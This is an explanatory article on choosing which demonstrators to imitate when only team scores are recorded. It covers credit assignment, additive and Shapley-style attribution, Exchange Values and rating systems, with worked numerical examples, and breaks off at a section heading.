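# Deciding whose demonstrations to imitate when only team outcomes are scored

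## Why does a team's score not show whom to copy?

Imitation learning trains an AI system on recordings of people, or of other programs, doing a task. The system learns to act as they did, so nobody has to define good performance. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) lists driving, helicopter flight and game playing among its uses. Many large datasets show people acting together, and some of those people behave badly. Often the only measure of quality is one score for the whole group.

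Suppose a camera films a junction in ten-minute stretches, and someone counts the accidents in each. A developer building a careful driving program wants to copy the careful drivers, but the counts don't show who they are. A stretch with one collision may contain forty drivers, most of whom did nothing wrong, and a stretch with no collisions may contain a reckless driver whom everyone else avoided. *Select to Perfect* (Franzmeyer, Elkind and colleagues, 2024) describes this traffic problem and similar ones in online discussions, which may turn hostile, and in football matches, where the final score is easy to get but one player's share in it is hard to work out.

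Each ten-minute stretch is an episode, which is one recorded run of a group at a task from start to finish. Each driver is a demonstrator, a person (or, in simulations, a program) whose recorded behaviour may be copied. An individual record is what one demonstrator observed and did within an episode. The team score is a single number for the whole episode. Here it is the accident count with a minus sign, so higher is better. Franzmeyer and colleagues call the rule that assigns this score the "desired value function". A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the trained system uses to choose its actions. It gives a probability to each possible action in any situation.

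### What cloning everyone produces

The simplest kind of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the recorded actions from the recorded situations. Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the policy predicts. *Quality over Quantity* (2026), a paper on choosing demonstrations for robots, uses the standard one, the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions:

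L(π) = − Σ log π(a | s)

The sum runs over every recorded pair of a situation s and an action a, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to that action in that situation. The formula does not include the team score. If 75 of 100 drivers brake at an amber light and 25 accelerate, a policy that brakes with probability p has a loss of −75 log p − 25 log(1 − p). This is smallest at p = 0.75, so the best clone by this measure accelerates a quarter of the time. A policy that always brakes has infinite loss, because it gives zero probability to the 25 recorded accelerations.

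Better learning does not solve this problem. Foster and colleagues prove limits on how far a clone's expected reward can fall short of the demonstrator's, but those limits apply whether the demonstrator is good or bad. With many demonstrators, the clone tends towards their average. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows this for an idealised case with unlimited data, in which a randomly chosen demonstrator responds to each situation. The policy with the lowest loss is then the unweighted average of the demonstrators' action probabilities. Its expected reward is the average of theirs, so at least one demonstrator does at least as well as the clone.

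An exception arises when a developer runs the trained policy at a low "temperature", a setting that makes it pick its most probable action nearly every time, much like taking a majority vote among the demonstrators. Zhang and colleagues trained chess models on games by players rated no higher than 1000 or 1300, and at low temperature both models played at about 1500. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them, which the researchers attribute to a lack of diversity in its data. Voting removes mistakes that are scattered among many people, but not a bad habit that most of them share. In some situations, most of the demonstrators are harmful. For example, the only drivers recorded doing 130 km/h past a school are reckless ones.

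Franzmeyer and colleagues measured the harm from copying everyone in Overcooked, a two-player cooking game scored by the soups the pair prepares. They simulated 100 demonstrators, a quarter of whom worked against their partners. In one kitchen layout, a policy cloned from all the demonstrators scored 40.8 on average, while one cloned only from the half with the highest estimated contributions scored 104.2. In a second layout the scores were 10.4 and 12.4, but results varied so much between training runs that the difference means little. Copying everyone can therefore do a lot of harm, but how much depends on the task.

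### Credit across people and across time

A trainer has to find the harmful conduct before leaving it out. This is an instance of the credit assignment problem, which is how to divide responsibility for a shared result among people or actions. In *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems*, Saleh Abadi and Soh (2025) distinguish structural credit assignment, which identifies the participant who caused the result, from temporal credit assignment, which identifies the earlier action that caused it.

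Chess has only the temporal form of the problem. In an example from *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), a player receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but only at the end of the game, and the last move alone is very unlikely to have earned the result. The usual shortcut is to give every action the same credit. Zhang (2026) points out in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, that one wrong step at turn 3 then gets the same penalty as dozens of correct steps after it.

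Traffic poses both problems at once, because a single score covers forty drivers and ten minutes of steering and braking. Saleh Abadi and Soh consider cooperative settings the hardest, because everyone receives the same reward and the two problems become entangled. Assigning credit is even harder when people come and go, since a driver who swerves and then leaves the camera's view may have caused a collision a minute later.

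Even a full record of what a team did may not show who was at fault. Teams of language-model agents offer a fairly easy test, since they leave full written logs. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports results on Who&When, a benchmark of failed team runs in which the task is to name the responsible agent and the decisive step. On its hand-crafted subset, a language model that screened the logs directly named the right agent 53% of the time and the right step 19% of the time. A log has many more steps than agents, so some of that gap would appear even with random guessing. Still, a trainer who relied on the model's step labels would usually blame the wrong action.

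Some tests of failure attribution are doubtful. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes errors planted by researchers with errors agents made on their own. A simple classifier that read one turn at a time tied with the much larger GPT-4.1. The classifier did better than GPT-4.1 on the planted errors but worse on the natural ones, which are the only kind that matter when deciding which people to copy. The ranking therefore depended on the mix of the two kinds of error.

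Sometimes the recording lacks the fact that would settle whom to copy. Zhang proves that a log of situations, actions and results can leave open even whether an action helped or hurt. His proof is abstract, but it applies to a driver who brakes exactly when a pedestrian is standing behind a parked van, out of the camera's view. The pedestrian is there half the time, and no accident ever happens. Perhaps the pedestrian would have stepped out if the driver hadn't braked, and braking at other times would have been harmless. In that case braking, compared with driving on, prevents an accident half the time. Or perhaps the pedestrian would have waited anyway, and braking when no pedestrian was there would have led to a rear-end collision. In that case braking causes an accident half the time. The recordings are identical in both cases, so no calculation on them can show which is true.

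Researchers have developed three families of method that work with the scores they have:

- Shapley-style attribution estimates each demonstrator's contribution, meaning how much that person's presence changes the expected team score, and copies only the people who rank highest. The Exchange Value of Franzmeyer and colleagues is one such estimate.
- Outcome-filtered cloning keeps only the high-scoring episodes and copies everyone in them.
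- Advantage weighting gives an action more influence on training the more its expected result exceeds the average expected in that situation.

When team recordings have no scores, *MisoDICE* (Bui and Mai, 2025) uses a language model and preference-based learning to identify the expert-quality ones. It too labels whole recordings, so the labels don't show which team members deserve the credit.

### Four demonstrators and six scores

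Suppose four people, A, B, C and D, play a cooperative game in pairs. Each adds a fixed amount to the score of any pair they join: A adds 6, B adds 3, C adds 2 and D adds 0. Every pair plays once. The trainer sees the team scores but does not know the individual amounts.

| Pair | Team score | Hidden contributions |
|---|---|---|
| AB | 9 | 6 + 3 |
| AC | 8 | 6 + 2 |
| AD | 6 | 6 + 0 |
| BC | 5 | 3 + 2 |
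| BD | 3 | 3 + 0 |
| CD | 2 | 2 + 0 |

Each person plays in three of the six episodes. If the episodes are equally long, plain cloning takes a quarter of its data from each person, including D. The average contribution is 2.75, which is below B's and less than half of A's. If a copy contributes as much as the person it copies, a policy that imitates one of the four at random in each episode contributes 2.75 on average. Two such policies playing together would average 5.5, the same as the average of the six recorded scores.

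A contributed all 6 points of AD's score, but the trainer has only one equation, a + d = 6, with two unknowns. Splits of 3 and 3, 0 and 6, and even 8 and −2 (if D got in the way) all fit it. The trainer also cannot be sure that individual contributions add up to the team's score, because A and D might each achieve nothing without the other, like two people carrying a sofa. Franzmeyer and colleagues point out that if two demonstrators appear only once, and in the same group, their contributions cannot be told apart and they must receive equal credit. Here A and D would get 3 points each, which puts D level with B.

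The other five scores help because they show how each person's partners did with someone else. How much they help depends on which pairs have played and on whether a pair's score is the sum of its members' contributions.

Even a trainer who knew that D added 0 points would not know which parts of D's individual record to copy. D may have stood still for the whole game, or made one move worth 4 points and another that lost 4. In the second case, the trainer would lose the good move by discarding the record and keep the bad one by copying all of it. A's record may also contain mistakes.

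### Who helped, whose data to use, and whose conduct to copy

A perfect ranking of A, B, C and D by contribution would show who helped the team most. A trainer also needs to know whose data trains the best policy and whose conduct people want a machine to repeat, and the answers to these three questions can differ.

The best performer can be the worst source of training data. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) had four language models demonstrate how to solve computing tasks by typing commands into a terminal. They kept about 8,100 successful runs from each, all on the same tasks, and trained two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, to imitate those runs. They then tested the smaller models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a standard set of such tasks. Scores are percentages.

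| Demonstrator | Its own test score | Qwen3-8B after copying it | Qwen3-32B after copying it | Demonstrator's actions that followed a relevant check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4 | 5.6 | 15.5 | 2.5 |
| GLM-5 | 56.2 | 8.6 | 19.5 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5 | 8.6 | 17.2 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3 | 10.5 | 20.6 | 13.4 |

Each run had a single demonstrator and every run succeeded, so it was clear who deserved the credit. Even so, the smaller models that imitated the strongest demonstrator performed worst. Yang and colleagues think the last column explains why. DeepSeek-V3.2 often looked at a file before changing it, which gave the smaller models a routine they could reuse, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 tended to go straight to the answer.

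Hiding DeepSeek's checking steps from Qwen3-32B during training lowered its score from 20.6% to 13.8%. Some of that drop must come from having less to learn from. In a fairer comparison, which hid equal numbers of steps, the score was 19.1% when the hidden steps were chosen at random and 17.2% when they were relevant checks. The checks seem to matter, though they probably don't explain the whole difference between demonstrators.

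The best demonstrator also depends on the learner. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) compared many pairings of demonstrator and learner on written reasoning. Very large models were often worse demonstrators than a much smaller one, and no simple rule based on size or model family picked the best pairing.

A trainer can also measure directly how useful each demonstration is. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) defines a demonstration's value as the change in the trained policy's expected result when that demonstration is given slightly more weight in training. By this measure, even a successful demonstration can make the policy worse. On a set of simulated robot tasks, policies trained on less than a third of the data matched the best existing ones. The method requires trial runs of the trained policy, which may be too risky for a driving program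 not yet shown to be safe.

A team score covers only part of what people care about, so the member who contributes most to it may not be the one they want copied. Franzmeyer and colleagues note that their own scores may capture safety, for example, and leave out everything else. A driver who bullies others out of the way may never have an accident, and would then rank among the best by accident count. More data won't fix this, because even a perfect estimate of contribution measures only contribution to that score. If A earns those 6 points by exploiting a bug in the game, A still comes first, and a policy that copies A will learn to exploit the bug.

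## When can team results reveal one person's contribution?

If a team's score is the sum of its members' contributions, the six pair scores for A, B, C and D are enough to work out what each person added. A scored 9 with B and 8 with C, while B and C scored 5 together. Adding the first two scores and subtracting the third gives twice A's contribution (9 + 8 − 5 = 12), so A adds 6. It follows that B adds 3, C adds 2, and D, who scored 6 with A, adds nothing.

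That calculation used four of the scores, and the other two can be used to check whether contributions add up. Four people can split into two pairs in three ways. If contributions add up, the two pairs' scores have the same total for every split, and here 9 + 2, 8 + 3 and 6 + 5 all make 11. If A and D had needed each other, like the two people carrying a sofa, the scores of AD and BC would have totalled more than those of the other splits.

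### The additive model

The general form of this calculation is the additive model:

Y = α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ + ε

Y is the score of a team with n members, each α is one member's contribution, and ε is noise, which is everything else that affected the score, such as luck or the weather. Because of the noise, no set of contributions fits every score exactly. The usual method is least squares, which picks the contributions that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

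Least squares gives a single answer only if people appear in different, overlapping teams. If A and D always play together, even a thousand episodes will reveal only the sum of their contributions.

Some mixing of teams may still not reveal each person's contribution. Suppose that A and B are strikers, C and D are goalkeepers, and every team has one of each. The trainer then sees only AC = 8, AD = 6, BC = 5 and BD = 3. The true contributions fit these scores, but so do 2 for A, −1 for B, 6 for C and 4 for D. Both solutions put A 3 points above B, and C 2 points above D, so the trainer can rank the strikers and rank the goalkeepers, but can't tell from the scores whether A adds more than C.

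*Teams* (Bonhomme, 2021) gives a general test for such cases. It uses a table with a row for each team and a column for each person, with 1 where the person was a member and 0 elsewhere. The scores determine everyone's contribution, apart from noise, if no column is a weighted sum of other columns. Two people who always play together fail the test because their columns are identical. The football example also fails, because A's column plus B's equals C's plus D's.

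The problem is much easier when some people sometimes work alone, because their solo results show their contributions directly. The trainer can subtract those contributions from the scores of teams they joined to find a teammate's contribution, then use that to find others'. But in many team sports nobody plays alone. Bonhomme points out that when one player replaces another in a team of five, the change in output shows the difference between the two but not what either adds. A trainer can rank people from such differences alone if a chain of replacements links them all. If a traffic camera gives every passing car a new identifier, its data contain no such links unless the trainer first groups similar drivers.

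### Economists and inventors

Bonhomme applied the additive model to articles that economists published between 1995 and 1999, scoring each article by its journal's quality. The sample had 6,509 authors, each with at least five articles. They had worked alone or changed co-authors often enough that he could solve for each author's contribution after dropping only 30 of them. He also analysed 5,896 inventors of computing and communications technology, scoring each patent by how often later patents cited it.

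His version of the model scales the sum by team size, since two economists don't produce twice as much as one. He estimates that a two-author article scores 34% higher than a solo article by authors of the same ability. The table shows how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between individuals, and how much more comes from strong people tending to work with each other.

| Team | Differences between individuals | Strong people working together |
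|---|---|---|
| Economists, one author | 33% | – |
| Economists, two authors | 19% | 17% |
| Economists, three authors | 14% | 20% |
| Inventors, one inventor | 38% | – |
| Inventors, two inventors | 32% | 6% |
| Inventors, three inventors | 19% | 12% |

More than half of the variation in every row comes from other factors. So a single article or patent is weak evidence about any one of the people who produced it, and the evidence gets weaker as the team grows.

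Bonhomme also fitted a model that allows for complementarity, where some people contribute more with certain partners. It sorts people into a few types and estimates the average score for every pair of types, without assuming that contributions add up. With four types, two economists of the top type averaged 23.3, two of the next type averaged 3.8, and pairs with one of each averaged 10.1. If contributions added up, 23.3 + 3.8 would equal twice 10.1, but the totals are about 27 and 20. For inventors, the same comparison gives about 140 and 107.

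With complementarity, a person's rank can depend on their partner. Economists of the lowest type scored slightly below the second-lowest type when working alone, but far above them when working with a partner of the top type (11.3 against 4.1). That comparison is shaky, because such pairs hardly ever occur in one variant of the model. Complementarity accounts for only about 2% of the variation in economists' scores and 5% to 8% in inventors', so an additive ranking is a reasonable first approximation, though it is least reliable for the strongest people, whom a trainer most wants to find.

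### Strong teammates and easy tasks

Ranking people by the average score of their teams can credit them for their teammates' contributions. If D played only with A, D's average would be 6. If B played only with C and D, B's average would be 4, so D would rank above B despite adding nothing. This is the effect of sorting, the tendency of strong people to end up with strong teammates.

Experts' judgments of an individual can still depend partly on how teammates perform, even when the experts have watched the person at work. Brox and Lechner (2024), in *Teamwork and Spillover Effects in Performance Evaluations*, studied ten seasons of the Bundesliga, Germany's top football league. They measured how well a player's teammates shot, which is largely outside the player's control, by comparing the teammates' goals with the number expected from their chances. When teammates shot at their best rather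 than their worst, managers were 13% less likely to drop the player from the next starting line-up, and journalists rated the player almost 11% higher.

The additive model can account for strong teammates by estimating their contributions and subtracting them. Accounting for easy tasks is harder. A driver who only works at night, when the roads are empty, will have few accidents, and the least-squares estimate of the driver's contribution will include the effect of the empty roads. The trainer can add a term for the time of day, but this works only if some drivers work both by day and by night. Otherwise, the effects of the driver and the time of day can't be separated, just as the contributions of two people who always play together can't be.

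Sometimes the recording leaves out a condition that affected the team's score. Bonhomme's method assumes that the noise in the score doesn't depend on who joined the team, given their abilities. That assumption fails if people can tell in advance which projects will go well and join those. An experienced driver who stays at home whenever the roads look icy will seem safer than one who has to go out, even if they drive equally well.

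### Random teams

Random assignment removes this problem, because nobody can choose good teammates or easy tasks. In *Team Players*, Weidmann and Deming (2020) randomly assigned the same people to several groups. They first tested each person alone on three kinds of puzzle: completing visual patterns, finding the highest point of a hidden function, and memorising words, pictures and stories. The participants then visited a laboratory twice and worked in two different groups of three each time. Weidmann and Deming drew the groups at random, with one stronger, one middling and one weaker solver in each. The final sample had 255 people and 343 groups.

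The researchers predicted each group's score from its members' individual results. For each person, they then averaged the amounts by which that person's groups beat or missed the prediction. They call someone whose groups consistently beat it a "team player". They estimate that a person one standard deviation above average on this measure raises a group's score by 0.127 standard deviations, about 60% as much as the same advantage in individual skill. An effect this large appeared in only 2.9% of simulated random allocations of people to groups. A trainer would usually want to measure a person's whole contribution, including skill. Without the adjustment for skill, the estimate is 0.244 standard deviations.

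This is fairly good evidence that some people improve their teams by more than their own skill would predict, but much weaker evidence about who those people are. Each person worked in at most four groups, and Weidmann and Deming call the individual estimates "relatively noisy". They checked the estimates against scores on a code-breaking task that they hadn't used to make them. Groups with a higher average estimate scored higher, by 0.153 standard deviations for each standard deviation in that average, but a result that size could easily be chance (p = 0.162).

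The experiment also suggests that some contributions are hard to copy. In the memory task, most groups gave each member different material to memorise. People remembered more when their teammates were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, even though those teammates had not seen the material and could not help with the answers. Weidmann and Deming think such teammates may motivate others to try harder. If so, a record of a team player's own answers would miss much of what made that person valuable, and a policy cloned from that record probably would too.

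### What happens when people change teams

The additive model also assumes that people contribute the same amount whoever they play with. Zhang, Muric and Ferrara (2022), in *Individual and Collective Performance Deteriorate in a New Team*, examined this in professional matches of Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, a shooting game between teams of five. They compared teams before and after a change of one player, allowing for the team's earlier performance. Immediately after the change, the odds of winning were 27% lower, so a team that would otherwise win half its matches would win about 42%. The gap narrowed as the new team gained experience. Players who moved to a new team also got slightly fewer kills at first and died slightly more often.

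Teams often replace a player because something has already gone wrong, so the change may not have caused the whole drop in scores. But even a smaller effect is a problem, because the trainer needs people to change teams to separate their contributions. Changing teams lowers scores for a while, and least squares may therefore underestimate the newcomer's contribution. The trainer can add a term to the model for how long the team has been together or leave out the first few episodes after each change. The first remedy needs a good guess about how quickly teams settle, and the second throws away data.

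### Why an apparent lead shrinks

Even with well-mixed teams and constant contributions, noise makes people look more different than they are. Suppose that true contributions have a variance of 1 across people, and that each episode gives a reading of one person's contribution with an error variance of 9. Averaging n independent episodes divides the error variance by n, so after 9 episodes it is 1. The estimates then have a variance of 2, and only half of it reflects real differences between people. The share that is real is the shrinkage factor:

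k = true variance / (true variance + error variance per episode / n) = 1 / (1 + 9/9) = 0.5

To predict someone's true lead over the average, the trainer multiplies the apparent lead by k. When k is 0.5, a person who seems to be 2 points above average is probably about 1 point above it, so the apparent lead should shrink by half as new episodes come in. The value of k is 0.1 after one episode, 0.8 after 36 and 0.9 after 81. In practice, the trainer must also estimate the teammates' contributions, which adds error and lowers k.

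Shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged if everyone has the same number of episodes, but it can reverse the ranking if the numbers differ. For example, someone 3 points above average after one episode has an expected lead of 0.3 points, while someone 1 point above average after 36 episodes has an expected lead of 0.8 points and is the better person to copy.

The distortion is large in real data. Without a correction for noise, Bonhomme's estimate of the variance due to differences between economists was 33% too high for solo articles and 91% too high for articles with three authors. Strong inventors also seemed to avoid each other slightly until the correction showed that they tended to work together. Noise hid this sorting because a team's score determines the sum of its members' contributions more precisely than each contribution, so overestimating one member tends to mean underestimating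 another.

Weidmann and Deming planned to report the spread of their raw individual estimates, but dropped this measure because it would have overstated the effect. Their estimated standard deviation of 0.127 corresponds to a true variance of about 0.016. If the skill-adjusted group scores had a standard deviation of, for example, 0.5, four groups per person would give a shrinkage factor of only about 0.2.

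Picking the top few people makes the exaggeration worse, because people reach the top of a noisy ranking through both merit and luck. Take 100 people with the variances above and 9 episodes each. If merit and luck both follow a bell curve, the ten highest estimates will average about 2.5 points above the mean, but those ten people's true contributions will average about 1.2. Copying them is still better than copying everyone, though a trainer who knew the true contributions could have picked ten people averaging about 1.7. If all 100 people were equally good, luck alone would still make the top ten appear about 1.7 points above average.

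A trainer can get an unbiased estimate of how good the chosen people are by ranking everyone on half of the episodes and measuring the top-ranked people on the other half. The luck that helped them rank highly doesn't carry over to the other half. However, the ranking is noisier because it uses only half as many episodes.

### Rating players from match results

The same statistical problem arises in online games, where arranging even matches requires a rating for each player but often only team results are available. *TrueSkill(TM)*, by Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, describes the system that Microsoft uses for this. For each player, TrueSkill stores an estimate of skill and a measure of its uncertainty. It treats a team's performance as the sum of its members' performances, so it is a version of the additive model. After each match it raises the winners' estimates and lowers the losers', with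 larger changes for players whose skill is less certain. New players start at the same estimate and move away from it only as results accumulate, which has much the same effect as shrinkage.

Like the additive model, TrueSkill cannot separate the contributions of two players who always play together. If they start with the same rating, their ratings will stay equal, even if one of them does all the work.

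Microsoft publishes the minimum number of games the system needs to identify a player's skill. The last column below shows that number divided by the number of people in a match, which gives the total match results needed per player in the pool.

| Match format | Games each player needs | Match results per person in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| One against one | 12 | 6.0 |
| Four against four | 46 | 5.8 |
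| Eight against eight | 91 | 5.7 |

The last column hardly changes. A win or a loss contains a small, fixed amount of information, which is spread over more people in larger teams. As teams grow, a trainer therefore needs about the same number of recordings per person in the pool, but each person must appear in many more of them. More detailed results help, and 10 games per player are enough when four teams of two compete and the system is given their finishing order.

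TrueSkill uses only that order and ignores the score (Graepel and Herbrich, 2006). A 5–0 win counts the same as a 1–0 win, and a stretch of road with one accident would count the same as a stretch with ten if each came second to a stretch with none. *Score-based Bayesian Skill Learning* (Graepel, 2012) extends the system to numerical scores and gives each player separate attacking and defending skills. That would suit a trainer with accident counts better, though it was designed for matches between two sides.

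### Recording one person at a time

Developers who collect their own data can avoid much of this work by rotating people among teams at random, as Weidmann and Deming did, or by recording one person at a time.

*R2BC* (Round-Robin Behavior Cloning), by Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025), took the second approach with teams of robots. A person controls one robot for an episode while the others follow their current policies, then moves to the next robot. At regular intervals, behaviour cloning updates each robot's policy using only the demonstrations given for that robot. Because one known person produced every demonstrated action, the trainer doesn't have to divide a team score among several demonstrators.

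The researchers first tested R2BC on four simulated tasks for two or three robots, using a program in place of the human demonstrator. R2BC matched or beat cloning from demonstrations in which an expert program controlled all the robots at once. The researchers suggest that the half-trained teammates helped because their mistakes forced the demonstrator to show how to recover.

They then gave demonstrations themselves and ran the resulting policies on three physical robots. When the robots had to push a block together, R2BC scored 5.9 times as high as cloning from one person who steered all three robots at once (p = 0.013). When they had to drive to separate goals, it scored 3.25 times as high, but the results varied so much that the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.077). The comparison also favored R2BC, since the person steering three robots had to work two game controllers at the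 same time. Three skilled people with one robot each might have produced much better demonstrations.

R2BC can't be used on existing recordings, such as the film of the junction, and it doesn't check whether the demonstrator is any good. *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Mattson and Brown, 2026) starts with R2BC policies and improves them by trial and error, which requires a known reward and many practice runs. In a simulated task where three robots lift a package balanced on a beam, the demonstrator succeeded 37% of the time, the R2BC policies 29%, and the improved policies 42%.

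## How do Shapley values and Exchange Values rank demonstrators?

Most developers have to use existing recordings, and in many of these a person's contribution depends on who else is in the team, which the additive model can't describe. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951, defines each person's contribution for any set of team scores, even when the scores aren't sums of individual amounts.

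The Shapley value credits each player with the change in the team's score when they join. That change depends on who joined earlier, so it is averaged over every possible joining order. Franzmeyer and colleagues give an example in which player 1 scores 2 alone (v(1) = 2), player 2 scores 4 alone (v(2) = 4), and together they score 10 (v(1,2) = 10).

| Order of arrival | Player 1 adds | Player 2 adds |
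|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 2, then 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 4 | 6 |

The pair scores 4 points more than the two players' solo scores combined, and the Shapley value splits those 4 points equally.

For n people, the Shapley value of person i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S without person i, including the empty group, which scores 0. |S| is the number of people in S. The first bracket is the share of all arrival orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i, and the second is how much i adds to the group's score by joining.

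The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the score of the whole group, as 4 and 6 add up to 10.
- Symmetry: two people who would change every group's score by the same amount get the same value.
- Dummy player: someone who never changes any group's score gets zero.
- Additivity: if the team score is the sum of two other scores, each person's value is the sum of their values for those two scores.

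The last axiom is about adding scores, so it doesn't assume that people's contributions add up. A trainer who counts both accidents and delays can work out credit for each and then add the results. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value* lists only three axioms because Shapley's original version of efficiency also covers dummy players.

### Scores that nobody has recorded

Every term in the formula compares a group with the same group plus one person, but recordings rarely allow that comparison. Franzmeyer and colleagues point out that football teams never field twelve players, so no match result shows what a player would add to a full team of eleven.

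The same thing happens with A, B, C and D, who played only in pairs. Their Shapley values depend on the scores of 15 groups: four single players, six pairs, four trios and the full group of four. The trainer has only the six pair scores. Adding a person to a pair makes a trio, and removing one leaves a single player, so the trainer can't compute even one term of the formula. The number of groups roughly doubles with each extra person, and 20 people can form more than a million. A trainer with old recordings can't sample the missing scores, unlike experimenters who can run any group, for instance by switching off members of a team of language models.

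### Replacing people instead of adding them

Franzmeyer and colleagues get round this with substitutions, which leave the size of the team unchanged. A person's Exchange Value is the expected change in team score when that person replaces a randomly chosen other. If every team has the same size, this comes to

EVᵢ = (mean score of teams with i) − (mean score of teams without i)

To see why, take a random team that includes i and replace i with a random outsider. The result is a random team without i, so the average effect of the swap is the difference between the two means. For the four people in the example:

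| Person | Mean score with the person | Mean score without | Exchange Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.67 | 3.33 | 4.33 |
| B | 5.67 | 5.33 | 0.33 |
| C | 5.00 | 6.00 | −1.00 |
| D | 3.67 | 7.33 | −3.67 |

The order matches the hidden contributions of 6, 3, 2 and 0. A negative Exchange Value means only that someone does worse than the average of the others, so it depends on who else is in the pool. C's value is negative even though C adds 2 points to any pair, because the other three add 3 on average. D adds nothing but gets −3.67 instead of 0, so the Exchange Value violates the dummy-player axiom.

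Exchange Values always sum to zero, apart from rounding, because every swap that puts A in D's place is cancelled out by the reverse swap. So if all the drivers in a pool are equally skilled, each gets a value of zero, whether they are all good or all bad.

Unlike the additive model, the definition allows for partners who work especially well together. Suppose A and D together scored 12 instead of 6. The Exchange Values of A and D would each rise by 2, and those of B and C would each fall by 2. D would then tie with B at −1.67, although D would still add nothing when paired with B or C. The Exchange Value averages over partners, so it can't show that D is useful only with A.

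### How the two values are related

When groups of every size have scores, the Exchange Value averages the difference between the two means over all sizes from 1 to n − 1. A short calculation then links it to the Shapley value. Let Wₖ be the mean score of groups of k people that include person i, and Oₖ the mean score of groups of k that don't. In a random order of arrival, i is equally likely to come first, second or in any other place, so

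φᵢ = (1/n) × [ (W₁ − O₀) + (W₂ − O₁) + … + (Wₙ − Oₙ₋₁) ]

O₀ is the score of the empty group, which is 0, and Wₙ is the score of the whole group, v(N). Pairing the remaining terms by group size gives

φᵢ = (1/n) × [ v(N) + (W₁ − O₁) + … + (Wₙ₋₁ − Oₙ₋₁) ]

The differences in this second version are the ones that the Exchange Value averages. There are n − 1 of them, so their sum is (n − 1) times EVᵢ, and

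EVᵢ = n/(n − 1) × ( φᵢ − v(N)/n )

The trainer calculates the Exchange Value by subtracting an equal share of the whole group's score from the Shapley value and scaling up the result. In the two-player example, an equal share is 5, so Shapley values of 4 and 6 differ from it by −1 and 1, which are doubled to give Exchange Values of −2 and 2. Both values rank demonstrators in the same order because the share and the scaling factor are the same for everyone. When some group sizes are missing, the trainer can't compute the Shapley value but can still estimate the Exchange Value by averaging over the sizes that exist.

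In *Rankings and values for team games*, Hernández-Lamoneda and Sánchez-Sánchez (2010) showed that there is "essentially a unique ranking" of the players when only teams of one size can have a nonzero score. One way to see why is to consider any rule that treats everyone alike and computes a person's value as a weighted sum of team scores. The rule can use only two weights, one for teams that include the person and one for teams that don't. The scores of these two groups add up to the same total for every person, so the rule must rank people by the total score of the teams they were in, unless it reverses that order or ties everyone.

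If every possible team has played equally often, the Exchange Value therefore ranks people exactly as their teams' average scores do. The methods can disagree seriously only when some teams are missing or have played more often than others, as in almost all real recordings.

### Estimating from the teams that happened to play

When some teams were never recorded, the simplest estimate uses the same formula but averages only over the recorded episodes. This works well if the recorded teams are close to a random sample, but it can fail badly if they aren't. Suppose B and C played together three times, A played once with each of the others, and the remaining pairs never played.

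| Person | Exchange Value from all six pairs | Estimate from the uneven sample |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.33 | 2.67 |
| B | 0.33 | −1.00 |
| C | −1.00 | −1.75 |
| D | −3.67 | −0.40 |

D moves up to second place. D's only partner was A, while B and C mostly worked with each other. Least squares would correct for this sorting, but it assumes that contributions add up, whereas the difference of means assumes that teams form more or less at random. A trainer should prefer the method whose assumption is closer to the truth.

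Even with random teams, the estimate needs many episodes per person. Its standard error is roughly the standard deviation of the team scores divided by the square root of the number of episodes in which the person appears. If accident counts at the junction have a standard deviation of 2, the error is about 1 accident for a driver who appears in 4 stretches of film and 0.2 for one who appears in 100. With forty drivers on the road, even a reckless one may add less than 0.2 accidents per stretch, so 100 stretches may be too few to detect the effect.

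### Pooling people who seem alike

Franzmeyer and colleagues reduce the number of episodes needed by sorting people into clusters and treating each cluster as one demonstrator. A cluster of ten drivers with 10 episodes each then supplies about as much evidence as one driver with 100. They give each person the Exchange Value of their cluster and choose the clusters that maximize the variance of these values across people.

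The four-person example shows why a large variance is a good sign. The table gives five of the seven ways to divide A, B, C and D into two clusters.

| Clusters | Exchange Values of the clusters | Variance across the four people |
|---|---|---|
| A and BCD | 4.33 and −1.44 | 6.26 |
| AB and CD | 2.33 and −2.33 | 5.44 |
| ABC and D | 1.22 and −3.67 | 4.48 |
| AC and BD | 1.67 and −1.67 | 2.78 |
| AD and BC | 0.33 and −0.33 | 0.11 |

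Putting the best and worst players together, as in the last row, makes the clusters look almost equal. The individual Exchange Values have a variance of 8.33, and any clustering loses the part of that variance that lies within clusters. The method therefore picks the clustering that loses the least variance, which here puts A in a cluster by itself.

The trainer can compare clusterings without knowing anyone's individual value, but only by assuming that a team's score is the sum of its members' contributions and that everyone in a cluster contributes the same amount. For example, suppose the clusters are AB and CD. A and B together score 9, C and D together score 2, and the four mixed pairs average 5.5. Contributions of 4.5 each from A and B and 1 each from C and D fit all three numbers. If A and D scored well only with each other, a single amount per cluster could not describe that.

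Choosing the clustering with the largest variance also favors those that reflect luck. Some of the many possible clusterings will have high variance just because they separate people who happened to be in good episodes from people who happened to be in bad ones. The risk of this grows as the number of episodes per person falls, and is greatest when each person appears only once.

### When every identifier is new

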